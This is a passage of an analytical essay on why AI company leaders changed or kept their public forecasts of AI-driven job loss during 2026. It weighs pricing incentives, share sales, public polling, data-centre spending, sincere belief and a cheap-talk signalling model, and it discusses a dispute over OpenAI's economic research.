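The employment studies found no mass unemployment by late 2026, but they couldn't show how more capable AI would affect jobs, so executives could warn or reassure without contradicting the official figures. Their choice may have depended on how their companies made money.

### Do the statements follow the pricing?

The last column of the table gives the message that each of the eight companies' pricing favours. A vendor that charges per seat loses revenue when its customers cut staff, while one that charges for usage does not. The table omits IBM because its mix of software, consulting and cloud services doesn't clearly favour either message.

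| Company | Main charging basis | Position in 2025 | Latest position by late 2026 | Message its pricing favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Seats, with growing usage charges | AI is not reducing the number of seats | AI helps with tasks and does not replace roles | Reassurance |
| Salesforce | Seats, plus credits and flat agreements | AI agents let it cut its own support staff; customers' job cuts are no worry | As in December 2025 | Reassurance |
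| Anthropic | Mostly usage | Half of entry-level office jobs could go | Lasting job loss is "a decent possibility"; no forecast | Either |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and usage | Whole classes of jobs will go and others will appear | A "jobs apocalypse" is unlikely but "still may" happen | Either |
| Google | Advertising, seats and cloud usage | More engineers at Google; disruption for society | Tasks are easier to automate than jobs | Either |
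| Amazon | Retail and cloud usage | Fewer corporate staff at Amazon | AI can also create jobs | Either |
| Meta | Advertising | AI will write most of Meta's code | More jobs, if companies use AI in the right way | Neither |
| Nvidia | Chips | AI changes every job and creates many | The forecast of 50% losses is "ridiculous" | Either |

Pricing gives only two of the eight companies a reason to favour a particular message, so it would explain little of the debate even if both companies' statements matched it perfectly. Microsoft's statements are the better match. In December 2025, when investors' biggest fear was a fall in seats, Jha told them that AI wasn't reducing seats.

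Microsoft's timing fits poorly with the theory that pricing shapes what executives say. Suleyman forecast the automation of most office tasks in February 2026, while Microsoft still depended heavily on per-user fees. He softened the forecast in June, after Nadella had announced in April that every per-user business would also charge for usage. Under the theory, that change should have made job cuts easier for Microsoft to talk about. Suleyman's job may explain the February forecast better than Microsoft's pricing does, since he ran the division that builds AI models. Nadella's call in June for companies to treat agents like employees does fit the theory, since Microsoft had begun charging for agents' work.

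Salesforce fits this explanation poorly. Benioff publicized that AI agents had taken over work from about 4,000 of the company's support staff. That message could help sell Agentforce, which Salesforce then billed by use, but it could hurt subscriptions sold per user, because customers with fewer employees need fewer of them.

Incentives are a weaker explanation for the disagreement between Anthropic and Nvidia. Both companies earn more when customers use more AI, but Amodei gave the gloomiest forecast in the industry, and Huang has publicly disputed it for more than a year. If pricing decided what companies say about job loss, these two should say similar things.

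Pricing does help explain one detail, since companies that sell tokens would be expected to talk more about growth as their models improve. Amodei's May remark about the remaining tenth and Anthropic's S-1 both fit this prediction. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, quotes the filing's estimate that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of value worldwide in 2025. The filing describes Anthropic's opportunity as being to "expand this value". But by June Amodei was again talking about lasting job loss, although Anthropic's models had not become worse.

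### The order of events

Most of the rival explanations depend on timing, so the dates matter.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans" |
| February | Suleyman forecasts the automation of most office tasks; Jassy talks about AI creating jobs |
| 30 March | A national poll finds that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities |
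| 5 May | Amodei says the remaining tenth of a job expands |
| 26 May | Altman says he is "delighted to be wrong" |
| Same week | Anthropic raises $65 billion; its co-founder Olah warns of displacement "at very large scale" |
| 1 June | Anthropic files a confidential draft of its S-1 |
| 8 June | Suleyman says he had been talking about tasks |
| By 11 June | Amodei's essay warns of "enduring job loss" |
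| September | Anthropic publishes scenarios with unemployment of up to 11.9% |
| 26 October | Anthropic makes its S-1 public |
| November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

### A calm labour market

The simplest explanation is that executives looked at the figures and changed their minds. A year after Amodei's forecast, American unemployment was still a little over 4%, and it had not risen faster among the workers most exposed to AI. Altman gave a similar reason soon after his Sydney speech, telling CNBC that the industry had underestimated its ability to "keep people at the center of everything", according to Tech Brew. He added that the companies he knew that used AI most were also hiring most, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's July article. Employers had also been disappointed by automation. Ford's chief executive had predicted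 that AI would halve white-collar jobs, but Tech Brew reports that the company was rehiring engineers to fix quality problems that automation could not solve.

But the figures showed just as little disruption in January and February. Amodei agreed in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, but he still warned about job losses.

A year without mass job loss should also have changed an honest forecaster's estimate only slightly. Suppose that in May 2025 someone saw a 50% chance of mass job loss by May 2030, equally likely to arrive in any of the five years. After one year without it, the chance falls to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. If perhaps half of the paths to mass job loss would have visibly raised unemployment in the first year, the chance falls to a third instead, which is a real change but still frighteningly high. Amodei had given a range of one to five years, and the earliest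 date in that range had only just arrived when he spoke in New York.

The data also became less reassuring. In November, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effect may be showing up as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Axios had described almost the same thing in May 2025 as the beginning of the process Amodei feared. An executive following the evidence should have been more worried in November than in May.

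### Share sales

A company about to sell shares has good reason not to frighten the public, regulators or investors. Altman and Amodei both sounded more hopeful in the month their companies were preparing to file. Axios quotes Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast about communications, describing such talk as "part fundraising".

The timing of Anthropic's statements counts against the simple version of this account, because a chief executive who chose his words to sell shares would hardly have warned of lasting job loss just as his company was filing to go public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) puts the company's $65 billion funding round, at a valuation of $965 billion, in the last week of May. Olah gave his warning that same week. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June. Within ten days, Amodei had published an essay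 about lasting job loss, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) had reported that he wanted governments to tax companies like his own.

American securities law discourages companies from promoting themselves while they prepare a share sale, and Anthropic's notice contained little beyond the fact of the filing. A lawyer might have objected more to a cheerful essay about Anthropic's prospects than to a gloomy one about public policy. The June essay is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of independence than it first appears, but this doesn't make it evidence for the share-sale account.

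The filing may explain the missing numbers in Amodei's June essay better than it explains the essay's tone. Even so, Anthropic's September scenario paper led to headlines such as "How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs" (Jassem, 2026) about a month before the S-1 became public. If Anthropic mainly wanted to avoid alarm, it could have held the paper until after the share sale.

New shareholders also have limited power to discipline Amodei. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and an independent trust can elect most of the board. He would still care about the share price, but he does not have to fear that investors who dislike his essays will dismiss him.

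This explanation fits OpenAI better, since Altman's admission came a week after Reuters reported that the company would file to go public within weeks. But it can't explain why the leaders of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon softened, because those companies had been public for years. According to 凤凰网科技, Jassy was already talking to CNBC in February about AI's potential to create jobs, three months before the labs changed their tone.

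Scherer, writing in December, refers to Anthropic's stock-market debut the month before, which allows a better test. If the share sale was restraining Amodei, he should start giving figures and dates again now that it is over, but a few weeks of trading is too short a time to judge.

### Public hostility, regulation and taxes

This explanation requires hostility to AI to have risen before executives softened their positions, and it did. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March 2026, showed Americans becoming more pessimistic as they used AI more. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* reports that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in the March 2026 poll, and the share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. Amodei's hopeful remark came five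 weeks after the poll.

Public hostility also affects every company in the table, including those already listed on the stock market. It could reduce their sales, make it harder to get permission to build data centres and worsen the political climate for them. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported in August that Anthropic's finance chief was meeting potential investors and that the prospectus would list the backlash as a "key risk factor".

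If the executives were trying to calm people, they had little success. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found that worry about job loss was still rising in late June. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to make those companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

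*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar results from a separate poll of 2,140 adults in late September. In total, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said protecting American workers should be an extremely or very important goal of government AI policy. The margin of error was 2.9 points. By contrast, in a poll by Stanford and Berkeley researchers described by 凤凰网科技, 77% of technology founders wanted the United States to accelerate AI innovation as fast as possible, compared with about half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats.

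The executives may have helped cause the fear they later tried to calm. Bezos told CNBC in May that people worried about their jobs because clever people kept telling them to. The polls can't show whether he was right, because companies spending heavily on AI also made well-publicised layoffs that year.

Amodei's behaviour again does not fit the theory. In June he described the backlash as part of an unusual opportunity for legislation, and called public concern "democratic accountability working as it should". He thought hostility to data centres was largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties, and that people would keep expressing those anxieties indirectly until someone offered real answers.

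Amodei's critics instead say his gloom is meant to invite rules that suit Anthropic. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. The charge has some force against Amodei's safety proposals, because a large lab can afford tests that might put a small one out of business. It is weak on jobs, because a tax on AI revenue costs the most for the company with the most revenue, and Scherer describes Anthropic as the leading developer of generative AI by revenue.

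OpenAI's behaviour looks more like a response to the threat of regulation. In April it proposed a public wealth fund, which would make sense mainly if AI moved a great deal of income from workers to owners. In May Altman played down that danger.

### Paying for the data centres

Stout argued in February that AI companies had to predict mass job losses because smaller claims would not justify their spending. Anthropic's filing has since provided better evidence for that view than he had. Mills reports $750 billion of computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion. Scherer puts its total spending commitments at nearly $1 trillion and reads the $40 trillion figure as a claim that AI could do virtually all knowledge work.

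That reading goes further than the filing, which describes making knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive". Meeting the commitments wouldn't require mass replacement either. Assuming the $750 billion is spread over ten years, it comes to $75 billion a year. Computing took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and at that ratio the company would need about $136 billion of revenue a year, or a third of 1% of $40 trillion. If Anthropic could charge a tenth of the value it creates, it would have to make the world's knowledge workers 3.4% more productive to earn that much.

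If five companies had bills of that size, they would together need a gain of 17% from every knowledge worker in the world, including the many who barely use AI. That is close to the 20% that Stout thought too dull for investors. The industry as a whole does need to promise large gains, but saying that everyone will work a fifth faster is enough, and it frightens fewer people than saying that half of them will lose their jobs.

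The timing also does not fit the idea that spending drove the forecasts. Meta sharply raised its planned investment in 2026, while Zuckerberg went from talking about AI engineers to talking about the prospect of more jobs. If spending had driven his forecasts, they should have become more pessimistic as it rose.

The share-sale and spending explanations also contradict each other. Both start from the need to raise money, but Stout thinks investors reward gloomy predictions about jobs, while others think executives dropped those predictions to please investors. Either could be true of some investors at some times. But someone who accepts both can explain any statement, gloomy or not, by the need to raise money, so that motive is doubtful when nothing else supports it.

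### Sincere belief

Executives may mean what they say. When OpenAI had nothing to sell, Altman predicted that technology would eliminate jobs. Amodei issued his warning in May 2025 and, according to Lichtenberg, repeated it on 60 Minutes that November. He restated the danger in January and June 2026. The hopeful remark to bankers is the one exception among the five statements.

Amodei has also said things that no adviser would recommend, such as putting the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reports. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. That dispute was not about employment, but it shows that Anthropic will sometimes lose business over its beliefs.

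Executives' beliefs about AI are hard to separate from their financial interests because people choose which companies to start or work for. Someone who expects AI to do most human work is more likely to found an AI lab, and someone who thinks AI is a tool for office staff is more likely to stay in office software. Their forecasts would then match their companies' business even if they never adjusted what they said to suit revenue. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that the people building AI are so close to it that "they lose perspective".

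The executives' sincere beliefs explain what they forecast better than when they forecast it. Huang, Amodei and Bezos have each mostly kept to one view of what AI will do. But the difference in audience explains more easily than sincerity why Amodei stressed the hopeful half of his view to bankers and the worrying half to policymakers. Zuckerberg also gave analysts and employees different accounts of Meta's job cuts on consecutive days.

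### When a self-interested forecast carries information

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows more than the listener and has reasons to mislead them. Others later called this kind of communication "cheap talk", because the speaker gives up nothing by saying it and nobody can check it at the time. Such talk can still inform people, but only roughly, and it becomes less informative as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

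Suppose AI will eliminate some share of entry-level office jobs within five years, and the public thinks every figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. An executive knows the true figure but wants the public to believe it is ten points higher, perhaps because that makes the product sound powerful. If the public trusted exact numbers, the executive would add ten points. Once the public learned to subtract ten, the executive would add twenty, and exact numbers would soon carry no information.

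A vaguer message can still be credible. In this example, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%". People who hear them expect the middle of each range, which is 15% or 65%. If the truth is exactly 30%, the executive would like people to believe 40%, which is 25 points from both, so lying gains nothing. If the truth is below 30%, the executive prefers that people believe 15%, and if it is above 30%, 65%, so both messages are honest. With a bias of 25 points or more, no message is credible and people should ignore the speaker.

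"Below 30%" is a much narrower range than "above 30%", so reassurance from someone who gains by alarming people is more informative than their alarm. If an executive instead wants people to believe a figure ten points too low, the cut-off moves to 70%, and a warning is more informative than reassurance.

Suleyman's February forecast is more interesting than Jha's reassurance because Microsoft sells software licences by the seat. Predicting the automation of most office tasks went against part of the company's interest, although it suited his own division. Huang's steady optimism is weaker evidence than its consistency suggests, because he sells chips to companies that want to avoid a public backlash.

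Amodei is the difficult case because nobody knows the direction of his bias, so listeners cannot correct for it. A forecast of mass job loss may attract corporate buyers and investors but repel voters and regulators. The 74% of Americans with little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies may have decided that these leaders are too biased for their statements to mean anything.

In Crawford and Sobel's model the speaker knows the truth, but no executive knows what AI will do to employment by 2030. At best, a forecast reveals what the executive believes. A forecast with a number and a date also departs from the model, because people can check it later and the speaker's reputation suffers if it is wrong. Amodei took that risk in 2025 but not in June 2026, so listeners learned less from his later warning, however gloomy it was.

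### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Research ought to be more reliable than speeches because outsiders can check the method, but a company can still decide which results to publish. In December 2025 Wired reported a dispute about this at OpenAI, summarised in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Tom Cunningham, an economist on the company's research team, had left in September. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had also left.

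People who spoke to Wired anonymously thought that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job displacement, and that it preferred favourable findings. One recent example was a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him.

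OpenAI denies suppressing research. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it also puts AI into the world. Rob Friedlander, a spokesman, said OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team's work covered disruption as well as benefits.

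These positions conflict less than they seem to. Kwon's message can mean that a company should offer solutions along with bad news, and a researcher who has to wait for the solution may see that as censorship. A team can also grow while its managers become more selective about what it publishes. eWeek names no study that OpenAI blocked and relies heavily on unnamed sources, so the allegation is plausible but unproven.

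A lab could badly mislead readers just by choosing which accurate studies to publish. For example, if five of its ten studies found harm to workers, and it published only one of those along with the five favourable ones, readers would see favourable results in five out of six studies.

The dispute also bears on Altman's reversal, because Cunningham left eight months before Altman announced that he was delighted to be wrong. If the allegation is right, OpenAI was becoming more careful about bad economic news well before Altman softened his position, and before the spring employment figures that might have justified the change. That would suggest commercial or political motives explain the reversal better than new evidence does.

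Anthropic has a better record here, though that record was easier to earn than it looks. Its finding of no clear effect on unemployment undercut Amodei's warnings about job loss, but it also suits a company that sells AI. Publishing the weak evidence of harm to young workers was more telling, because that evidence goes against the company's commercial interest.

### Whether prices reveal more than speeches

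A price change loses a company money if the belief behind it is wrong, so it should be better evidence of what the company expects than an interview is. Suppose a vendor charges a customer $100,000 a month for 1,000 users and offers to cover unlimited users for a flat $70,000 a month instead. The offer makes sense only if the vendor expects the customer to drop below 700 users. The discount a vendor accepts to stop charging per user is therefore a rough measure of the job cuts it expects.

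Few real changes are that clear. Intercom comes closest, because it accepted an expected loss on each resolution partly to avoid depending on seats that customers might no longer need. Zendesk's move to unlimited seats in November 2026 may reflect a similar expectation, depending on how much revenue it gave up.

GitHub's change reveals much less. GitHub gave up nothing by adding token charges to its existing fee, and the cost of serving heavy users was reason enough to add them. Most of the vendors that moved to usage pricing had the same problem, so their new prices can't show whether they also expected customers to cut staff.

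Benioff's return to per-user pricing is much less reassuring about jobs than his remarks. It seems to show confidence that his customers will keep their staff, but the price rise he had in mind would make up for the revenue lost to deep job cuts.

Anthropic's computing commitments are strong evidence that it expects customers to use far more AI, because it must make some of the payments even if they don't. But the commitments don't show whether it expects AI to replace workers. Ten firms that each replace half their staff could run up the same token bill as ten firms that double their output with the staff they have.
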